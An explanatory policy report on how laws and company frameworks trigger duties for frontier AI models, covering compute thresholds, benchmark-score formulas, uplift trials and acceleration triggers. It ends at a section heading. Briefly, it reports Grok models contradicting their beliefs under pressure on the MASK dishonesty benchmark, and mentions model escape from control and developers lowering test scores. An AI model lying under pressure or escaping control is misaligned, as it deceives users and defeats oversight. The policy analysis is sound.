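# Real-world capability thresholds and benchmark scores as triggers for AI regulation

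## What are the two kinds of trigger?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually cover only frontier models, the small group of general-purpose models at the leading edge of the field. These laws impose duties such as safety testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. Each law needs a trigger, the condition that brings its duties into force for a given model or developer. Without one, companies and regulators cannot tell whether the law applies.

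A real-world threshold is a trigger based on what a model enables in the world. For instance, a government might attach duties to any model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A score trigger takes effect when a model reaches a stated score on a named benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or on a group of benchmarks. Most of the rules that governments have adopted rely instead on the number of computing operations used to train the model. Computing power is a useful comparison throughout this report because it shows what a regulator gains and loses by choosing something easy to measure.

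A real-world threshold describes what the government is worried about, so it stays relevant as the technology changes. But nobody can measure "meaningful help" directly. A benchmark score is a number that a second laboratory or government can in principle reproduce, though it may not mean much three years later. Much of the disagreement over triggers is about how to trade lasting relevance against reproducibility.

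Real-world thresholds for misuse are generally based on uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a task over a stated baseline without it. The baseline is whatever the person is assumed to have already, such as a search engine, a university library, or last year's models. The choice of baseline matters a good deal because the same model can give a student large uplift over a library and almost none over an older model that anyone can download.

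### What stands in for what

Legislatures cannot measure risk directly, so every trigger measures a proxy for it. The most indirect proxy is computing power. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations (usually floating-point operations, or FLOP), and models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a computing threshold as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with nested proxies are prone to stop serving their purpose.

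A test score is more direct evidence of capability than a count of operations, because it records something the model did. But a model's answers to written virology questions are still only indirect evidence of how much it could help someone at a laboratory bench. A test used as indirect evidence of a real-world capability is called a proxy test.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. Computing power becomes a less reliable guide to capability when engineers find more efficient ways to train models, because a model below the computing-power threshold can then do what only models above it could do before. A high benchmark score may not reflect real-world ability, since a model can answer exam questions well but be unable to guide someone through an experiment that has gone wrong. Risk depends on ability, but also on who has access to the model, what safeguards the developer adds and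 whether anyone wants to cause harm. A model that only government agencies use poses different risks from one that the public can use, even if the two have identical abilities.

A law could instead define the regulated models directly by their risk. *Legal Considerations* sees an advantage in this, because the law could then leave out models that are highly capable but demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, which is already much harder to measure than computing power. A developer can also estimate the computing power of a training run before starting it, but can't test the model until it exists. A capability trigger of either kind therefore suits rules about release better than rules about training.

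The stand-ins can still be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to state clearly what outcome they want, choose the threshold accordingly, and keep the power to replace the measure itself as well as the number attached to it. Without the power to replace the measure, a legislature could raise a computing limit but could not switch to another measure once computing power stopped tracking capability.

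### Effects, tests and operations in three legal texts

Three texts from 2023 and 2024 show how drafters have combined these elements. The first is Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed that October. The second is California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It went through many versions, and the most relevant here is the one the state Senate passed in May 2024. The third is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and sets out the criteria for identifying them in Article 51 and Annex XIII.

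| Text | Words about effects | Words about tests | Computing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Lower barriers for non-experts to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful offensive cyber operations; evasion of human control | No test sets the line; developers report the results of adversarial testing | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as a stopgap |
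| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | "Hazardous capability": mass-casualty weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from a model acting autonomously | "Similar or greater performance" on commonly used benchmarks | More than 10²⁶ |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | "Systemic risk": significant impact on the EU market through reach or through negative effects | "Indicators and benchmarks", none of them named | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption |

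The American order has the plainest effects wording of the three. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by breadth and size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its leading example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. This wording describes uplift, but the order set no baseline and did not define "non-experts" or "substantially". The definition was based on what a model could do, so a model met it even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities.

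In practice the effects clause had little effect on which companies had to report. The order required companies to report on training, security and test results, and it told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions defining which models those reports covered. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, so a company in 2024 could tell whether it had to report by counting operations, without considering the sentence about non-experts. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

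SB 1047 came closest to putting a score trigger into binding law. Its May draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024, as measured by benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models. The drafters included this second test to account for progress in training methods. Without it, the law would not have covered a 2028 model that matched the largest models of 2024 using a tenth of the computing power.

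The clause depends on a predicted benchmark score rather than a measured one. It refers to a quantity of computing power "sufficiently large" to support an expectation about benchmark results, so the developer would have had to forecast a score from the planned training run. That fits a bill whose duties began before training. The drafters named no benchmark and no numerical score. Instead they used a reference model, a model whose performance sets the line. They defined it as a class of models that may not have existed yet, since *Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models of the time had used about 5×10²⁵ operations or fewer.

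A developer could also use benchmarks to claim an exemption for a covered model, if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. "Hazardous capability" was itself a real-world threshold, defined by casualties and dollar amounts, and the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. So the May draft used computing power and expected scores to decide which models the law covered, and real-world effects to decide which of those could be exempted from its heavier duties.

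*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports a fear that the benchmark clause would over time catch smaller models with similar general capability, even ones that did strictly worse on any given benchmark. The clause covered models with "similar or greater performance" but set no margin for "similar", so a model could score slightly worse on every benchmark and still be covered. In June the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the clause with a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million.

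The May draft covered a model if it passed either the computing test or the performance test, which guarded against the law covering too little as methods improved. From June, the bill replaced the performance test with a cost test and required a model to pass both that and the computing test, which guarded against the law covering too much as computing got cheaper. The May draft would cover a later model that matched the 2024 reference with 2×10²⁵ operations, but the later versions would not. The same is true of a model trained with 2×10²⁶ operations for $60 million after prices fell. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court or agency ever had to apply any of these tests.

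The European text has the most layers. Under Article 51, a model falls into the regulated class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators evaluate with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computing power used, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The presumption is rebuttable, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) confirms that a provider may contest it with evidence about what the model can do.

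The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve. A model at the frontier in 2024 may fall well short of it in 2026, although it can still help people do everything it could in 2024. The Californian reference was fixed at 2024, so it would have covered a growing share of new models over time. A fixed reference is better suited to a danger that begins at a certain level of ability, while a moving one suits a government that mainly wants to watch the newest and least understood models.

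The Act mentions effects in its definition of systemic risk. SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their negative effects. A regulator does not have to show such effects before the duties apply. Instead, the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the law, tells whoever chooses the thresholds and benchmarks that these should be "strong predictors" of capability and of the associated systemic risk.

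### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long described this choice as one between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, so a court only has to decide how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, so the court must also decide what speed was excessive on that road.

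A score trigger works like a speed limit. Someone chooses the benchmark, the score that counts and the test conditions in advance, so the only question left is whether a model reached that score. A real-world threshold such as "substantially lowering the barrier" is more like a ban on excessive speed, because someone still has to decide, for a particular model, how much lower is substantial and for whom.

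Benchmark triggers resemble rules, and effects triggers resemble standards, only to a degree, so the label on a clause can mislead. SB 1047's performance test mentions benchmarks, but it was closer to a standard than a rule because it depended on what one could "reasonably" expect on "commonly" used tests, and both words leave the decision for later. An effects clause can be somewhat more like a rule. California's definition of hazardous capability included a $500 million figure and a baseline, which left its future interpreters less to decide than the executive order did.

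Kaplow compares rules and standards mainly by their costs. Rules cost more to make, because somebody must work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, because people need advice about what they mean and officials must work out the content case by case. A rule is therefore worth the higher initial cost when the same situation comes up often. On that argument alone, frontier AI seems to suit standards, since only a few companies build models near any plausible line and a regulator could examine them one at a time. But frequency does not settle the matter here, because a company planning a large training run or a release needs to know its duties beforehand, and a release based on a wrong guess may be impossible to reverse once people have downloaded the model.

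He also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complicated a law is. A rule can be as detailed as its makers like, so a score trigger could be built from many tests even if a single test is crude. Standards also tend to become more like rules as they are applied. Once a court has decided that a certain speed was excessive on a certain road, the next driver has something close to a rule. The same could happen with AI. After a regulator finds that one model gives meaningful uplift, it has an obvious reference for judging the next.

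The distinction also affects who should write the trigger. *Legal Considerations* suggests that general descriptions of capability belong in statutes, while specific criteria for measuring it belong in agency regulations, which officials can revise more easily. The US order, the final version of SB 1047 and the EU Act all gave an executive body some power of this kind. But revising a regulation in the United States is still slow compared with the pace at which new models appear. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years.

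American agencies also lost some room to fill gaps in statutes when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Legal Considerations* applies this to a hypothetical federal law with SB 1047's performance clause. If Congress did not expressly authorize an agency to determine how much computing power now matches the 2024 reference, companies could challenge any figure the agency chose. Even with that authority, the agency might be unable to consider anything other than computing power when responding to a technical breakthrough. A legislature that wants officials to keep a score trigger current has to say so explicitly, and should probably let them change the test as well as the score.

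### What is in force

As of October 2026, no binding law discussed here relies on a benchmark score alone. The EU still classifies models by their high-impact capabilities, evaluated with technical tools and methodologies, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026. In the United States, the binding rules for frontier models come from the states and draw partly on an international pledge.

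At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether its models had crossed them. The governments behind the commitments let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, and the companies have worded theirs differently.

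California turned much of this practice into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk by its effects, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human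 oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which provides a rough baseline.

Computing power and revenue determine which companies the law covers. A company can check both from its own records, and no official has to find that a model is dangerous before the law applies. The law's real-world criteria determine what a covered company must look for, and the company writes the more exact thresholds itself.

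New York's RAISE Act has the same structure. In the version the state legislature passed in June 2025, the scope depended on more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and the act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It is not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

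The closest thing to a score trigger now comes from the federal government. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told security agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes the determination in consultation with other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

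This is not fully a score trigger, for two reasons. First, participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so crossing the line triggers only an invitation. Second, the order leaves unclear how much the score decides. The Director might set one threshold score for every model, or might judge each model individually, with benchmark results as one input among several. The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage could have gaps if the criteria are narrow or major developers don't take part.

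This remained unclear after the White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, the agencies may have a rule, but a developer without access to the framework faces something more like a standard, because it cannot look up the threshold and must ask.

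In the opinion piece *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of criteria. She proposes a practical remedy in which officials could keep their most sensitive tests classified and still publish a computing or capability screen, revised as models change, so that developers could tell whether to expect a review.

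## How would a benchmark-score trigger work?

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) set out a detailed design for a score trigger in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In their design, a regulator would combine several benchmark results into one number and compare it with the number for a chosen reference model. They wrote as external experts, and the Centre's editors warn against reading the proposal as the Commission's position. The method tests only whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" as the EU AI Act defines them, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether the Commission should use it to classify models.

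### Choosing the tests

The regulator first picks a set of benchmarks, perhaps with help from an expert group. Each benchmark should be widely accepted, which might mean that more than 100 papers cite it or that companies already use it to compare their best models. It should also measure general ability or a skill that the rest of the set misses. Developers may have to run the benchmark themselves, so it must be public and reasonably quick and cheap to run. The study suggests a rough limit of $1,000 in usage fees and three days of work for one skilled person. The regulator would exclude any test on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the ceiling. HumanEval may already have been close to that limit in 2025.

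The study proposes six tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The other two are reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test whether a model can use tools to complete longer software and machine-learning jobs. The study's formula uses only the first four tests.

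All six benchmarks measure general ability, which suits the AI Act's definition but would make them a poor trigger for a law about biological weapons. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly note that coding tests would not help to assess biological capabilities.

### From four scores to one number

The regulator then builds a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The study's table has 33 models. To standardise the scores, the regulator subtracts the test's average from each model's score and divides the result by a measure of how much scores on that test vary. The standardised score shows how far a model is above or below the average. Without this step, a test with scores ranging from 10% to 90% would have more influence than one with scores ranging from 30% to 50%.

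The next step is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few. Each model is plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each test. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along that direction becomes its score. The data therefore determine how much each test counts, so no official has to decide how to weight mathematics against programming.

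In the study's table, this main direction accounts for 69% of the variation among the models, and the next two account for 18% and 6%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the main direction as general capability, although they acknowledge that nobody has fully shown how to interpret it. Nearly a third of the variation among models does not affect the score, so a model with one exceptional skill could look ordinary.

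The study then converts the result into a formula that anyone can apply to raw scores, written as fractions so that 80% is 0.80:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. The four tests have almost equal weight in the main direction, between 23% and 26% each, so the multipliers differ mainly because of the standardising step. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were closest together, so a one-point gain on it counts for more after standardising. Subtracting 5.25 puts the average model in the table at zero.

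The study sets the threshold at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table below applies the formula to GPT-4o, an invented model and a model that answers every question correctly. Each entry shows how much a test adds to the total.

| Test | GPT-4o | Invented model | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 × 2.60 = 1.91 | 0.80 × 2.60 = 2.08 | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 × 3.27 = 1.44 | 0.60 × 3.27 = 1.96 | 3.27 |
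| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 × 2.30 = 1.09 | 0.70 × 2.30 = 1.61 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 × 1.98 = 1.79 | 0.90 × 1.98 = 1.78 | 1.98 |
| Constant | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| **Total** | **0.98** | **2.18** | **4.90** |

The hypothetical model is well above the threshold. The highest possible score is 4.90, and the best model in the study's table, OpenAI's o3-mini, had already reached 3.11. The scale can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but two models with perfect scores would get the same number even if one were far more capable.

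GPT-4o comes out at 0.98 here, just below the line it is supposed to set, because the printed multipliers are rounded. This doesn't matter in a research paper, but a law would have to specify how many decimal places to use.

Small errors in the test results matter more. Mistral Large, at 0.94, was the closest model below the threshold, and a gain of about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have put it over. Random errors of 2.5 points on each test would typically shift the combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of this size, found that the ranking of the 33 models hardly changed, and concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But two neighbouring models can swap places in a ranking that is stable overall, and if the threshold lies between them, the swap decides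 which one has to comply. A regulator could require repeat tests for any model close to the threshold.

The study also offers a simpler version, which rescales each test score to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can come from the same statistical method or from the regulator's own judgment. A plain average of the four scores gives GPT-4o 0.64 and the invented model 0.75. It puts the same nine of the 33 models at or above GPT-4o as the more complex method does, so in this example the choice of method did not change which models a law would cover. A plain average is much easier to explain to a court or a legislature, which seems a good reason to prefer it.

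### The line, the exits and the test conditions

The choice of reference model matters far more than the choice of formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily, as an illustration from February 2025, and added that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models meet the threshold. With o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 2.79, only two do, and the invented model at 2.18 is no longer covered. The researchers leave this choice to the enforcement authority because it depends on law, policy and attitudes to risk. The formula can identify models at least as capable as the reference, but it can't determine whether that level of capability should bring legal duties.

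To avoid the expense of running the full set of tests on weaker models, the study stops testing them early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and must score at least 40% and 45% respectively to go on to the other tests. These percentages are illustrative, but they work well for the models in the study's table. Testing would have stopped after MMLU-Pro for 19 of the 24 models below the line, and would not have stopped early for any of the other nine.

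But an early exit can miss an unusual model. A model that scored 60% on MMLU-Pro and 95% on the other three tests would leave after the first test, even though its combined score of 3.48 would be higher than that of any model in the table. The wording of the second exit also doesn't make clear whether a model leaves by missing either of the two marks or only by missing both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 36% on GPQA-diamond and just over 45% on MATH-level-5, so whether it would leave there depends on which reading is used.

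The regulator must also say how to run each test, since the same model can get different scores under different conditions. The study prescribes step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples in the prompt and a fixed setting for randomness. Developers would run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the other three tests. For the longer software tasks, the model would get tools to run commands, run Python code and edit files. Ideally the regulator would publish software that runs the tests this way.

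These test conditions are not designed to elicit a model's best performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that the method does not need the best possible elicitation because it only has to find differences between models. That is reasonable for a law that compares models with one another, but less suitable for a law about dangerous abilities, because a skilled user with better tools may get more out of a model than the official test did.

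DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had the third-lowest score in the table, −2.66, because it kept using up its allowance of text before submitting an answer. The study flags the run as broken, but in a working system this model would have left at the first exit, with 50% on MMLU-Pro. A failed run can look just like a weak model, so a regulator has to check surprisingly low scores as well as high ones.

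Developers may also want a low score. The study proposes banning them from training a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score, and relying on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's figure would count. According to the study, reputation should also help, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. Reputation seems the weakest safeguard, because a developer could submit a low score to the regulator and advertise a higher one from a more generous test.

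Every six months, the regulator would review the tests, the line and the instructions. It would replace tests that had become too easy and move the line to between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the best of the rest. The duties attached to a model could therefore lapse even though the model had not changed. Each review would also require judgment, because someone has to decide which models are the most advanced before placing the line beneath them. New tests or models in the table would change the weights, so a score of 2.18 in one edition could not be compared with a 2.18 in the next.

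### A trigger based on the speed of progress

A score trigger can also respond to how quickly scores are rising. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a trigger of this kind for automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. They use a method based on expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, but argue that nobody can yet model the harm from automated research that way because it has no historical precedent. If automated research greatly accelerated progress, defences against other risks might not keep up, so they measure the acceleration instead.

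Three companies have published thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI progresses at twice the rate it would without significant AI contributions to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's is met when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates but does not give a number.

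Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can be equivalent. A company that progresses at twice the normal rate for a year gains one extra year of progress. At five times the normal rate, it gains four extra months of progress each month, or one extra year in three months. The two are equivalent only if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal rate. The proposed common trigger is progress at no less than five times the normal rate for at least three months.

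To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale. Epoch can add harder tests as models improve, so the index has no fixed ceiling like the 4.90 in the Joint Research Centre formula. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the company's normal rate of progress, in index points per year, from its past models.
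2. Take the company's newest leading model and an earlier leading model from at least three months before. Divide the difference in their scores by the time between their releases.
3. Divide the second rate by the first. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is 5 or more.

The normal rate of progress has to come from a fixed past period, such as 2024. If the regulator kept updating the rate, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and progress might never appear to break the trend.

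Anterola and colleagues applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 and whose system card Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so under the three-month rule they compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. The gain was 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were also 16 points apart but separated by 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, and they concluded that Mythos did not cross the threshold. Using Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.29, which is still too low.

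The scores were read off a chart, but small errors would not change the conclusion. Changing the older gap by a point in either direction only moves the result to between 2.5 and 2.8, and Mythos would have had to score about 175 to reach 5. The normal rate is less certain because the Mythos calculation uses just two models, whereas the proposal calls for a trend line through a company's past scores. Anthropic also calculated these scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not comparable with Epoch's public figures.

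A result of 2.66 is also higher than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. It doesn't show that Anthropic crossed that threshold, because it covers only four and a half months and Anthropic also requires a plausible link to automation. But the choice of a common rule matters a great deal. A company that kept up 2.66 times its normal rate for a full year would gain more than the extra year of progress on which Anterola and colleagues base their equivalence, yet would never reach a threshold of 5. Anterola and colleagues describe their trigger as a floor, and companies could set stricter ones.

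They also acknowledge that the trigger is backward-looking. Mythos was not available to help with the research that produced its own jump in ability, so any acceleration it causes will show up only in later models. The index also cannot identify the cause of a jump. A company that suddenly bought far more computing power, or was catching up with its rivals, might reach 5 without any automation. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify extra safety measures whatever its cause. A harder problem for this design is that a company whose models improved at exactly the normal rate would never activate the trigger, however capable they became, so it could not replace a trigger based on the level of ability.

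### Companies that named a score

No government has tried either design, but two companies have tied commitments to a named benchmark. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, did so in its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024. It promised that once a newly trained model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy before substantial further development or public release. A score above 50% would not by itself mean that the model was dangerous.

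xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made a score a condition of release. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. The update came in August. In it, xAI (2025) set two limits for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

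Both limits concern how a model behaves, so a developer can meet them by changing the model's training or instructions without making it less capable. xAI used MASK as its numerical limit for loss of control, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model.

The first breach appears in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which is dated six days after the framework and reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It suggested that the rate might be partly due to safety training, which taught the model to answer any question without clear harmful intent. It also expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, and concluded that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The framework has no exception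 for coding models, and the card does not mention the limit. The card also states that xAI ran most of its usual safety tests on the model because it can serve as a general-purpose chat model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reports a less clear case. The same model scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, and the framework did not specify which mode counted. When xAI added a short instruction to be truthful, the scores fell to 21% and 54%. The released version did not include that instruction, so people could use the model in a mode that was over the limit. The limit applied to "models", but the score also depended on the mode and on a few lines of text that anyone building on the model could change.

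Later results stayed just inside the limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports dishonesty rates of 49% and 46% for the two modes of Grok 4.1, up from 43% for Grok 4. This increase made no difference under a pass-or-fail rule.

In December 2025, xAI reissued the framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept both limits. This gave the limits more legal weight, because California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The test then changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes "a modified version of the MASK dataset", while the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, issued under the company's new name, SpaceXAI, list a test called MASK-Rectified. There may be good reasons to correct a flawed benchmark, but a 50% limit may not set the same standard on the corrected test as on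 the original.

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped the limits and mentions neither MASK nor any numerical score (xAI, 2026). The company promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, which it decides through "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In Kaplow's terms, xAI replaced a rule with a standard. Outsiders could compare the 71.9% with the old limit and see that the model had failed, but under the new framework they have no number to check.

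## How is a real-world threshold tested?

Someone has to turn the wording of a real-world threshold into an experiment before outsiders have a number to check. For example, several companies use wording close to "meaningful uplift to novices" in their thresholds for biological weapons. To test a model against that phrase, an evaluator has to decide who counts as a novice, what task the novice attempts, what help is available without the model, and how large a gain is meaningful. These choices can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

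### Filling in the phrase

Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' thresholds and show that they describe the novice differently. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors, Anthropic to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors", which concerns resources as much as skill. Researchers need a more exact definition to decide whom to recruit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) relied on participants' own accounts of their background, and some participants had already worked on testing language models.

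The choice of participants can affect the result. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore find little uplift from a model that greatly helped second-year biology students.

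The test task is harder to choose, because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Instead, they ask volunteers to do a safer task that needs similar skills, or to write a plan that nobody carries out. A written plan doesn't show whether its writer could do the work. A laboratory trial does, but the researchers supply the room, equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find.

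OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that instead used Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Kimi K3 or an early version of Reflection's Beam model. The comparison measures what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available. Reflection cautions that the results were not statistically significant and that the study included no laboratory work.

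There is also no agreed size for a meaningful gain. Anthropic has used a doubling as a signal in some of its trials, but a doubling in a trial does not necessarily mean twice the danger outside it. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

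### Difference and ratio

Researchers express uplift in two ways. If p₀ is the share of people who succeed without the model and p₁ is the share who succeed with it, then:

Difference = p₁ − p₀

Ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

A rise in success rate from 5% to 10% is a difference of 5 percentage points and a ratio of 2. A rise from 50% to 55% is the same difference but a ratio of only 1.1. A rise from 1% to 2% also doubles the rate, though only one more person in a hundred succeeds. A law that refers to "substantial" uplift without specifying difference or ratio does not establish which of these rises is the largest.

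The difference is more useful for estimating harm because it gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people try, a rise from 5% to 10% adds 50 successes and a rise from 1% to 2% adds 10. The ratio's advantage is that it might stay the same on a harder real-world task, where fewer people succeed with or without help, but the trial cannot show whether it does. The ratio is also undefined if nobody in the baseline group succeeds, which is quite likely on the tasks that worry governments most.

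### The largest laboratory trial

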